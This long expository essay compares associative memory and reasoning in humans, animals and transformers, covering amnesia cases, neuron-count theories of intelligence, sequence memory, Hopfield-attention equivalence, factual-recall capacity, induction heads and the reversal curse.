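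Both findings can be true. The patients apparently build up ordinary knowledge through repetition, as the theory of a slow cortical learner predicts, but they can't acquire it quickly. It is less clear why they do better than patients injured as adults. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself. This explanation could still apply to injuries later in childhood, since *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, a case study, notes that damage in middle childhood or even early adolescence can lead to a similar pattern.

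The amount of surviving tissue also matters. Duff and colleagues cite a suggestion that a hippocampus about 40 per cent smaller than normal has lost almost all its neurons. But Jon could remember a few events, and a brain scan showed more hippocampal activity when he thought of them than when he thought of events he knew only as facts. His hippocampus evidently still had some function, so his case is not a test of growing up without one.

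### What the patients kept

The amnesic patients show that reasoning about a problem at hand does not require lasting memory for events. But they still had other kinds of associative memory, so their cases don't show that a person could reason without any. To answer any question on the test, H.M. had to get from the sound of each word to its meaning, which is recall by content.

Amnesic patients could also use chunks. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reports that they remember sentences better than random words, and digits better when these form a familiar pattern on a keypad. Their old knowledge still increases how much they can hold in mind. In semantic dementia, by contrast, the front of the temporal lobes and some frontal areas waste away. Patients lose much of their knowledge of what words and objects mean, although they can still recognise recent experiences fairly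 well. That knowledge is also an associative memory, and without it a patient would have little to reason with.

Amnesia may somewhat impair older knowledge too. Duff and colleagues describe a study in which patients listed only about half as many features of common objects, such as a shirt, as healthy people did. This had not shown up in ordinary naming tests because they measure only whether someone knows the word.

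Intelligence tests also leave out much of what people use intelligence for. The examiner provides the problem, and each item takes a few minutes at most. A scientist has to remember which experiments failed last month and why, and H.M. could not have done this. An IQ of 95 doesn't reflect the dependence that *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes in young people with the condition, who rely heavily on their families and teachers and can't become as independent as others their age.

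Anyone who says associative memory is what machines lack has to specify which kind. If they mean the hippocampal kind, the human evidence suggests that a system without it could answer hard questions well but would learn slowly from single events and struggle with projects that last weeks.

### Working memory and reasoning

H.M. could keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him. He was using working memory, which is closely related to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without specialised knowledge. Psychologists often measure fluid reasoning with matrix tests, which show a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. They measure working memory with tasks that combine storage with processing, such as checking a series of sums and then recalling all the answers in order.

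Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, summarise the correlations between fluid intelligence and working memory capacity. One meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48, which means that the two abilities share about 23 per cent of their variation among people. Another covered 14 data sets in which researchers had combined several tests of each ability to reduce measurement error. It found a correlation of 0.72, which means that about half the variation is shared, with a range from 0.41 to 1.00. A reanalysis by other researchers gave 0.85.

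The higher figures may be overestimates. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) cites a study in which a correlation of 0.94 fell to 0.74 once the researchers controlled for age, motivation, anxiety and openness to experience. In another study, the two abilities shared all their variation when participants had to hurry through the intelligence tests, but only 36 per cent when they had almost unlimited time.

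Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 people a matrix test while they did a second task, to find out whether working memory affects reasoning. Tasks that occupied the central executive, the part of working memory thought to direct attention, lowered the scores and explained 15 per cent of their variation. In a second study, the same tasks explained 40 per cent of the variation in scores on working memory tests. So working memory contributes to reasoning, but other things must too. Training working memory has not made people more intelligent. Across 87 studies, participants improved greatly at the tasks they practised and a little at other working memory tasks, but hardly at all at reading comprehension, arithmetic or other abilities related to intelligence.

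These results seem to support the capacity view, since people who can hold more in mind reason better, but psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. The limit might be the number of slots, interference between items, or, as Chuderski argues, the number of relations a person can keep track of. To understand "Anna is taller than Ben", someone has to remember both names and also attach Anna to the role of the taller person and Ben to that of the shorter. Chuderski also points out that a matrix test measures intelligence at least as well when people learn its rules in advance. The difficulty seems to lie less in discovering the rules than in keeping track of where each element fits in them.

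Such an attachment is itself a temporary association. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025), in *A tale of two algorithms*, propose that the hippocampus stores events by changing connections between cells, whereas the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds items in the activity of its cells without changing the connections. Researchers dispute whether the hippocampus also helps with temporary links. Yee, Hannula and colleagues (2014), in *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, concluded that it does, even over short delays. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes an earlier study in which five patients remembered up to six links between drawings and locations for one second. But they only had to judge whether a single link was correct, which may have made their memory look better than it was.

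Chuderski reports that long-term and associative memory predict differences in intelligence much less well than working memory does. This could mean that associative memory matters little for reasoning. It could also mean that nearly all healthy adults have enough of it, so comparing them would not reveal its importance.

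## Whether human intelligence came from a larger brain or a new kind of brain

Other species differ from us far more than healthy adults differ from one another. Added capacity was enough to get from an ape's mind to ours if human intelligence came from enlarging an ordinary primate brain, but not if our ancestors also needed a new mechanism.

### Counting neurons

An elephant has a much larger brain than a person. The traditional explanation for why it isn't more intelligent is that a large body needs a large brain to control it. But brain size relative to body size doesn't predict intelligence well either. The simplest measure ranks shrews above every other animal, and a more refined one ranks capuchin monkeys above chimpanzees. *Neurons And Intelligence*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, describes an alternative view that intelligence depends mainly on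 the number of neurons in the cortex. This view draws partly on research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel.

Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons because larger animals usually have larger neurons. An elephant has about 7,000 neurons in a milligram of brain tissue, a person about 25,000, and some birds up to 200,000. Primates are an exception among mammals, since their number of neurons increases roughly in proportion to brain size. People have about 15 billion cortical neurons and elephants about 5 billion. Chimpanzees have about a third as many neurons as people, according to AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019).

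This theory fits the evidence better if only neurons in the cortex are counted, because elephants have more neurons overall than people. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that researchers long thought only controlled movement. But AI Impacts notes that, according to more recent findings, the human cerebellum is also involved in thinking, so anyone defending the theory needs a reason to leave it out.

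Birds offer a way to separate size from layout. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, and columns of neurons run through them. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, has neither layers nor columns, and its neurons form clusters instead. AI Impacts chose two parrots and two monkeys with similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain:

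| | Larger count | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|
| Parrots | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |
| Monkeys | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

The researchers then asked 83 people to rate descriptions of the animals' behaviour in the wild, having removed what clues they could about which animals were birds. Participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals used tools. They rated neither birds nor monkeys higher as a group.

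This is weak evidence that the number of neurons matters more than how the brain arranges them. There were only four animals, and nobody checked the ratings against laboratory tests. The animals were also matched on whole-brain counts, although most of a bird's neurons are in the forebrain, which includes the pallium, and most of a mammal's are not. The pallium is the part that is supposed to matter, and the macaw probably had more neurons there than the squirrel monkey. The mammalian layout could therefore still have an advantage, since the monkey was rated about the same with what were probably fewer of these neurons.

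Whales are harder to explain. One study estimated that pilot whales, a kind of dolphin, have about 37 billion cortical neurons, roughly two and a half times as many as people. The count may be wrong, or the whales may be more intelligent than anyone has noticed. Slate Star Codex also quotes a review by the biologists Dicke and Roth, who found that the number of cortical neurons, combined with how closely they are packed and how fast signals travel between them, best predicts intelligence. Whales and elephants have a thin cortex, widely spaced neurons and slow connections.

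This explanation is compatible with the capacity view, since a brain with slow connections can do less computation per second. But adding speed and spacing to the theory makes it easier to fit the animals already studied. A better test would be to predict the abilities of species nobody has studied.

### Why more neurons should help with a puzzle

People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests. In brain-scan studies of thousands of people, the correlation is usually between about 0.2 and 0.3, so differences in brain volume account for only about 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Researchers don't know whether high scorers also have more neurons, partly because the counting method dissolves the brain and so can't be used on living people.

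This correlation may not explain differences between species. Brain size varies much less among humans than across species, and childhood health could affect both brain size and test scores. Similarly, leg length explains little of why one person runs faster than another, but we can't infer from that why horses outrun people.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Alexander asks why having more neurons should make someone more intelligent. Extra storage would help people remember more facts, but it is less clear how it would help them solve an unfamiliar matrix puzzle within a minute. A talented beginner may do better than someone who has practised thousands of these puzzles, even though the practised person has probably stored more patterns.

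His tentative answer is that people have more concepts than neurons, so the brain must represent several concepts with the same neurons. The fewer neurons it has, the more the concepts overlap and the less precisely it can use any one of them. Solving a puzzle means searching through many possible rules before the representation of the problem fades. With more neurons, the concepts would overlap less, so the search would be more accurate and the representation would fade more slowly.

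Alexander presents this as a guess, and no experiment supports it directly. But overlapping representations do interfere with each other in artificial networks. In Hopfield's network, for a fixed number of memories, interference relative to the correct signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. Fifty per cent more units would therefore reduce it by about 18 per cent. If brains behaved similarly, extra neurons could help with a new problem without storing anything new.

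A friend whom Alexander quotes adds that a larger network can represent a wider range of rules. In a network that is barely large enough, the right rule shares so many parts with wrong ones that getting better at one problem makes the network worse at another. A larger network would have more ways to represent a good solution and would find one sooner.

### A general rise in capacity

The most detailed case that size was enough comes from Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that genetic changes increased how much information the human brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. In their account, this general increase improved memory, attention and learning together, and made new kinds of thought possible. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to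 one special ability such as grammar or reasoning about other minds. They make no claim about why some people are more intelligent than others.

In one example task, an animal sees three wooden objects and has to tip over the odd one out to find food. Because the objects keep changing, the animal has to learn the rule rather than which object to choose. The next table gives the number of trials each group needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

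| Learners | Trials |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cantlon and Piantadosi write that the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as the chimpanzees, but the trial counts work out to about one eleventh. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. The chimpanzees and monkeys did learn the rule, which fits a difference in degree. But chimpanzees learned only 1.6 times as fast as monkeys, and children learned eleven times as fast as chimpanzees, although people have only about three times as many neurons. Either learning speed rises much faster than the number of neurons, or something else helped the children. For example, they could already talk, and many children play games that involve spotting the odd one out.

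Simple memory also differs widely between species. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours. Baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000, and pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000. In a card game that requires remembering the positions of matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with twelve for people.

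A difference in learning capacity can also change how an animal solves a problem. In reversal learning, an animal learns that A brings a reward and B does not, then the experimenter swaps the two. In a comparison of 79 primate species, apes and some other primates learned a general rule, roughly "if it stops working, switch". Prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, had to learn each new pairing almost from scratch.

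Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, however, that information capacity is difficult to measure directly, and much of their evidence consists of differences in learning speed and memory. This could make the theory circular, because low capacity can't explain slow learning if slow learning is the only sign of low capacity.

They often describe the change as an increase in neural density, but the total number of neurons must matter as well. Density would explain why crows and their relatives, with densities similar to those of primates, do so well on many tests. However, some birds have up to eight times as many neurons per milligram of brain as people do, so density alone would make those birds more intelligent than us.

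### Why four items might be a threshold

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how a larger memory could produce a new kind of ability. A learner can notice that the pair AB repeats only if they can hold all four items in mind, because AB and ABA do not contain the full repetition.

Suppose storing a letter, a number or an operation takes one unit of memory. Memorising AB takes two units, and no rule takes fewer. Memorising ABAB takes four, and so does the rule "repeat AB 2 times", which consists of two letters, an operation and a number. With ABABAB, the list takes six units and the rule still takes four, so the rule becomes worth learning. The learner can also use the rule to predict how the sequence might continue, which the list does not allow.

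Cantlon and Piantadosi did a similar calculation with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that generates a sequence. They compared every possible sequence with its shortest program, and found almost no programs shorter than their sequences until the model's memory could hold more than four or five items. With less memory, even an ideal learner would mostly have to memorise. They argue that many supposedly human abilities also need about four items, as in the analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar", which contains four.

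Some patterns do not need this much memory. A learner who remembers only the last item can keep predicting ABABAB by knowing that B follows A and A follows B. This does not work for ABBA, where B is followed first by another B and then by A, and it would not help the learner see that CDDC has the same form. The argument is therefore strongest for abstract patterns.

A more serious objection is that the model starts with operations for repeating, reversing and combining items, along with logic and recursion (applying a rule to its own output). Its results show that a learner with these operations also needs enough memory, but not that enough memory would produce them. A critic could accept every result and still say that human ancestors had to evolve the operations.

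The threshold is also close to what some animals can manage. After a year of practice, chimpanzees that briefly saw five numerals on a screen could touch their locations in order about as accurately as people. With six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people. If holding five items were enough to discover abstract rules, chimpanzees should be better at discovering them than they are. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that apes do much worse on most other memory tests, and that learning a rule requires holding the items for longer.

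They also cite a theorem about computers whose memory may grow with the length $n$ of the input. If the memory grows more slowly than $\log \log n$, the computer can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. But a brain has a fixed size, and $\log_2 \log_2 n$ is only 5 even for an input of four billion symbols. The theorem shows that more memory can make a difference in kind, but it doesn't show that apes and people differ in this way.

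### A special memory for sequences

The clearest rival explanation concerns how the brain represents order. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) reviewed 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell short sequences apart. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences. When the researchers repeated one pigeon experiment with people, they passed 95 per cent accuracy within 25 trials per sequence, whereas the pigeons had needed 1,000 to reach 85 per cent.

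Cantlon and Piantadosi cite this review as evidence for their theory, and it shows a large gap between people and other animals. But Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed among the animal species. If a general capacity that varies gradually across species explained the results, monkeys should have clearly outperformed pigeons. The results look more like one large gap than a gradual rise, although the comparison was rough because the experiments used different tasks and few included primates.

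Cantlon and Piantadosi also misreport two results. They write that macaques took 400 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, but the review gives 70 per cent. They also treat two pigeon results as one. The pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA in about 300 trials, but barely improved at telling BAB from AAB over 2,000 trials. The separate results are more informative because they show that the same birds found one pair easy and the other nearly impossible.

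Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this by supposing that animals don't store order at all. Each stimulus leaves a trace of strength $m$, which grows while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{up}}\,(1-m) & \text{while the stimulus is present}\\ -r_{\text{down}}\,m & \text{while it is absent}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{up}}$ and $r_{\text{down}}$ set how fast the trace grows and fades. Suppose a stimulus's trace moves halfway to 1 while the stimulus is present, and falls to a quarter of its value while another stimulus is present. After the sequence AB, the trace of A is 0.125 and that of B is 0.5. The closer another sequence's traces are to these values, the harder that sequence is to tell from AB.

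| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

Animals confuse the sequence AB most with BB and least with AA, as expected if they have this memory. Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. People found the different pairs about equally hard to tell apart, as if they recorded which stimulus came first and which came second.

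If this is right, enlarging an animal's brain would be a poor way to improve its memory for order. In the example, the trace of a past stimulus shrinks to a quarter of its size with each new stimulus. A brain could compensate by averaging over more neurons, but random error falls only with the square root of the number of neurons, so remembering each additional stimulus would require 16 times as many. A memory that records positions directly grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

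However, the trace model doesn't explain why animals need hundreds of trials or how they gradually improve, as *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (2025) points out. Animals also forget single stimuli quickly. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* reports that other species do worse after even short delays, while people can match an arbitrary stimulus without error after 48 hours. This difference doesn't involve order, so it fits a general difference in memory better than one specific to sequences.

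### Whether the sequence tests are fair

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the usual tests of sequence memory are unfair to animals because the order of two coloured lights has no meaning. In their version, an experimenter dropped two items into an opaque tube. A paper ball dropped in first stopped the food from falling out of reach. The participant then chose between the tube and a poorer reward. In a control version, the order predicted the reward equally well, but the food came from a separate box, so the paper ball had no effect on it.

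Knowing the cause helped people. Adults chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent in the control version. For children, the figures were 78 and 52 per cent. The cause made no significant difference to 3-year-olds, who did poorly in both versions, or to 11-year-olds, who did well in both, but it helped children of every age in between. The monkeys did not reach the test. None of the three chimpanzees that completed 300 trials had met the required standard by then, though one of them, Masindi, met it after 324. In an earlier study with meaningless sequences, bonobos had not learned a similar task in 2,400 trials.

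Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), who support the sequence hypothesis, replied in the same journal with *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge*. They pointed out that monkeys and apes had struggled even with this easier task and that people had learned it much faster. Reindl and colleagues had themselves concluded that the gap is still large. They think earlier studies exaggerated it, but one successful chimpanzee is too little evidence to show by how much.

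The children's results are more informative. Most school-age children did badly without a causal clue, which is surprising if people have an inborn memory for order. But *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* describes a well-known study in which seven-month-old infants recognised an abstract pattern in new syllables. Perhaps people can notice order from infancy but take years to learn when it matters in a test.

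*Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) disputes the wider claim that animals can't run through events in their minds, citing evidence that birds and mammals form predictive maps and simulate events during sleep. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory seems to have drawn no direct reply, and Reindl and colleagues list it as one of several that could explain the remaining gap.

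### Relations and symbols

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that only humans understand relations between relations. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations rather than two objects. Apes and young children often fail such tasks. If other species lack the ability entirely, a larger version of their brains might not have it either.

Crows and some monkeys, however, can match a pair of identical shapes with another pair of identical shapes, and a pair of different shapes with another pair of different shapes. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as evidence that the ability is a matter of degree. A critic could answer that an animal might solve the task by noticing how varied each picture looks, without comparing relations.

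Chimpanzees do better when they have learned a token for "same" or "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi explain that a symbol packs a relation into a single item, which frees up memory, as chunking does for people. This fits their theory, but the token gives the chimpanzee a better way to represent the problem without adding neurons, and supporters of the structure view also consider such representations important.

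Dehaene and colleagues argue that people have a special ability to think in symbols and to nest structures inside one another. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, classes this as a theory of an inborn, specialised ability. In a relevant experiment, people and macaques learned sequences of symbols that they could extend either as a simple list or as nested pairs. Adults and children in the United States and Indigenous adults in the Amazon tended to choose nesting. Macaques did so only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as macaques.

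The extra training shows that macaques could learn nesting, and that people prefer it before anyone has taught them the task. Children with better working memory chose nesting more often, which suggests that memory capacity affects even this preference. But all the children have human brains, so this correlation can't rule out an inborn human bias towards nesting.

### What culture adds

Much of what separates us from chimpanzees may lie outside the brain, in the knowledge that people learn from earlier generations and add to. Many other species learn from each other but don't build up knowledge in this way. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) examines whether a small difference in the ability to communicate could produce a large difference over many generations.

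A simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose each generation discovers $a$ new facts and passes a fraction $p$ of everything it knows to the next. The total levels off at

$$\frac{a}{1-p}.$$

If each generation passes on half of its knowledge, the total levels off at twice what one generation discovers. If it passes on 90 per cent, the total levels off at ten times what one generation discovers, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. So two species with similar brains could end up with very different amounts of knowledge.

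Some human abilities depend on culture. The encyclopedia entry reports that exact counting, once thought to be universal, depends on number words, which some languages lack. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares the marks of early hunter-gatherers in Europe with later writing. Sequences of these marks could carry roughly as much information as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform, the writing of ancient Mesopotamia. This doesn't show what the marks meant, but it suggests that people had enough mental capacity for such a system tens of thousands of years before they began writing sentences.

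The capacity view is consistent with much of this, since culture supplies training data. But that makes it harder to say how much of the difference between species comes from the brain, because a human adult has a larger brain than a chimpanzee and has also learned from far better data.

One study compared a bonobo and a child who had learned from similar data, since both had grown up with a keyboard of symbols and people who spoke English to them. The child was two when the nine-month test began, and the bonobo was about eight. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo's extra years of experience had not closed the gap, just as extra speed would probably not be enough for Vinge's dog.

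The bonobo understood more than he could produce. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals don't represent order. He had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which require the listener to keep several things in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that memory was his main limit. The evidence comes from only one bonobo and one child, but it fits limited capacity better than a complete inability to use word order.

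## Associative memory inside transformers

A transformer already contains two associative memories. One uses attention to work on the text in the context window. The other is in the parameters, where training has linked names to facts. People who say that machines lack associative memory are usually comparing them with the brain.

### From an energy function to attention

A dense associative memory with an exponential energy function can tell an enormous number of patterns apart, but its units take only the values +1 and −1. A transformer's vectors can contain any numbers. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore changed the energy in two ways. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and they added half the squared length of the state, which keeps the numbers from growing without limit. For a state $q$ and stored patterns $k_1,\dots,k_N$, the energy is

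$$E(q)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta\,k_i\cdot q}+\frac12\,q\cdot q+\text{constant}.$$

The dot product $k_i\cdot q$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the pattern matches the state. The sharpness $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match outweighs the others.

Differentiating the energy gives the direction in which it rises fastest:

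$$\nabla E=q-\sum_i p_i k_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\beta\,k_i\cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,k_j\cdot q}}.$$

The weights $p_i$ are the softmax of the match scores. Subtracting the whole gradient from $q$ leaves the new state

$$q_{\text{new}}=\sum_i p_i k_i.$$

This step never raises the energy, although a step this long could in principle overshoot. The logarithmic term curves downwards everywhere, so a flat surface that touches it at $q$ never lies below it. Replacing the term with that surface gives a bowl-shaped function that never lies below the true energy, touches it at $q$ and has its lowest point at $q_{\text{new}}$. The true energy at $q_{\text{new}}$ is therefore no higher than at $q$.

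If the queries are the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the patterns are the rows of $K$, the update is $\text{softmax}(\beta QK^T)K$. When $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, this is the attention formula with $K$ in place of $V$. Multiplying the result by another parameter matrix turns the returned keys into values.

### One query and three keys

Suppose keys have four entries, so that $\beta=1/\sqrt4=0.5$, and the query is $(2,1,2,0)$.

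| Key | Match with the query | Match times 0.5 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.705 |
| (0, 2, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.035 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.259 |

A Hopfield network mixes the keys using these weights and moves its state to about (1.93, 0.59, 1.41, 0.07), which is closest to the first key. A transformer computes the same three weights but uses them to mix the values paired with the keys.

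### Where the equivalence ends

A Hopfield network repeats its update until its state stops changing, while a transformer's attention layer applies the update once. The next layer has different parameters and computes new queries and keys, so it doesn't continue the same process.

The difference can matter. In the example, repeating the update until the state settles gives the three keys weights of about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.64. The third key gets the most weight, although the query matched the first one best, because the third resembles both of the others. If $\beta$ were 1 instead of 0.5, the network would settle on a state with about 98 per cent of the weight on the first key. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update is usually enough when the keys are well separated, and that the error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. They also found that attention in trained transformers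 mostly averages over all the keys in early layers and over smaller groups in later ones. Much of attention therefore does not recall a single item.

The other difference is that the network in the derivation returns a version of the key itself, whereas a transformer returns separately learned values. The proof that the energy falls therefore no longer applies, as Masumura and Taki (2025) point out in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*.

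Without that guarantee, a system that feeds its output back into its input may never settle into a fixed state. Poc-López and Aguilera (2024), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, analysed a very simple transformer with one attention layer, a window of four tokens and only two possible values for each number. It could repeat a cycle or become chaotic, depending on how random they made its choice of the next token. They chose the settings by hand to obtain varied behaviour, so their result shows that attention can produce these patterns, not that large models usually do.

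### A memory that carries over between layers

Masumura and Taki asked what ordinary attention leaves out of the Hopfield model. The full model has one group of units that holds the current state and another that records how well each memory matches it. Both groups take time to respond. Ordinary attention follows from the model only if the second group responds instantly and so keeps no trace of earlier matches.

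Masumura and Taki let them respond slowly. Each layer $n$ then has a hidden state $h_n$ that blends its own match scores with those of earlier layers:

$$h_n=\alpha h_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)\,q_nK_n^T.$$

The layer applies softmax to $h_n$ instead of to its own scores. With $\alpha=0.5$, half of $h_n$ comes from the current layer. The change adds no parameters and little computation.

They trained models with and without the hidden state and compared their perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters improved from 22.87 to 20.70, while an ordinary version with 350 million parameters reached 20.85. On this fairly small collection of Wikipedia text, adding the hidden state therefore improved perplexity slightly more than nearly tripling the number of parameters did. It also kept the vectors of different tokens distinct in deep layers, where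 they otherwise tend to become almost identical. In a model with the newer LLaMA design, however, perplexity fell only from 14.49 to 14.29, which is a drop in loss of about 0.014, compared with about 0.10 for the small GPT-2. Perhaps the newer design had already fixed most of the same weakness.

### Facts in the weights

The simplest way to hold facts in parameters is a single table of numbers $W$. If each name has a key vector $v_i$ and each answer a vector $u_i$, the table can store all the pairs as a sum of products:

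$$W=\sum_i u_iv_i^T,\qquad Wv_1=u_1\,(v_1\cdot v_1)+\sum_{i\neq1}u_i\,(v_i\cdot v_1).$$

Multiplying the table by the first key gives the first answer plus interference from the other pairs. The model then compares the result with every possible answer and chooses the best match. It only has to rank the correct answer first, whereas a Hopfield network has to reproduce it exactly. So a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can store a number of pairs that grows almost as fast as $d^2$, while the number of patterns a classical Hopfield network can store grows only as fast as $d$.

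Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, trained such tables, and small two-layer networks, on more and more pairs until their accuracy fell below 99 per cent. The number of pairs they could store grew in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. Nichani and colleagues also proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that had to find a subject and a relation, such as "George Washington" and "birth year", among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. Either the attention part or the feed-forward part could store the facts, so one can be smaller if the other is large enough.

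Their analysis of training in a simplified version suggests how some false answers arise. The model first learns which answers fit the relation and only later which one fits the subject. In between, if asked for Washington's birth year, it would give a plausible year chosen without regard to Washington.

### How many facts fit

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the exact limit for a single table when the vectors are random and the table is very large. The largest number of pairs $p$ that it can recall without error satisfies

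$$p\log p=\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

They derived the limit for a simpler problem in which every key has its own list of wrong answers. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) then proved it for the original problem, in which all the keys share one list.

The logarithm is natural. A table chosen at random ranks the right answer first with probability $1/p$ for each key, and so for all $p$ keys with probability $(1/p)^p$. Giorlandino and colleagues write this as $e^{-p\log p}$, which is correct only for the natural logarithm. For $d=1{,}000$, the right-hand side is 500,000 and the natural logarithm gives about 46,500 pairs, whereas base ten would give 100,000 and base two about 33,300.

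A table with a million parameters can hold about 46,500 associations, or about one for every 21.5 parameters. Doubling $d$ quadruples the parameters but raises the limit only 3.6 times, to about 166,000 associations. The limit grows more slowly than the parameter count because choosing one answer from a longer list takes more information, which $\log p$ measures. Counted in bits, the limit is about 0.72 per parameter at every size.

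Real tables of moderate size do somewhat better than the formula. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure for $d=1{,}000$ to roughly 67,000. The number of pairs a table can store also depends on how it learns. The plain sum of products reaches only $p\log p=d^2/8$, or about 13,200 pairs, because the scores of the right answers vary widely and some fall below a competitor's. The best table has the same million parameters, but their values raise the score of every right answer just above that of its strongest competitor.

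### Induction heads

Training also builds associative memories that no designer specified. A transformer layer runs several attention operations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Zoltan Ferreby" and "Zoltan" appears again two pages later, the head raises the probability of "Ferreby", even if the name never occurs in the training data.

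The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. To keep it simple, suppose each name is one token.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds "Ferreby" now also records that "Zoltan" came before it.
2. When "Zoltan" appears again, the induction head forms a query that amounts to "a position preceded by Zoltan".
3. The key at the position of "Ferreby" matches, and the head returns that position's value, which favours "Ferreby" as the next token.

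The second head can find the right position only because the first has changed that position's key. Together, the two heads can use an association after one occurrence without changing the parameters, but the model loses the association when the text leaves the context window.

Induction heads pose a difficulty for the strong structure view because, although the architecture provides attention and layers, ordinary next-token training produces the particular arrangement that continues a name. Architecture still matters, since the mechanism depends on matching by content and on having more than one layer.

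### The reversal curse

Associations in the weights have a direction. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, describes models that learn "A is B" in training and then fail to give A when asked about B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs to test in reverse. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent of those pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to protect people's privacy, which may have lowered the 33 per cent figure, but models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

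In separate experiments with invented facts, larger models did no better. The Decoder reported that Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote that there was "no improvement in scaling from 350M to 175B parameters".

The sum of products explains why recall can fail in one direction. A table that has stored only the link from France to Paris responds to the key for France, but a question about Paris retrieves nothing because no entry has Paris as its key. A Hopfield network that stored both names as one pattern could start from either. Next-token training mostly creates one-way links, because it trains the model to predict later text from earlier text.

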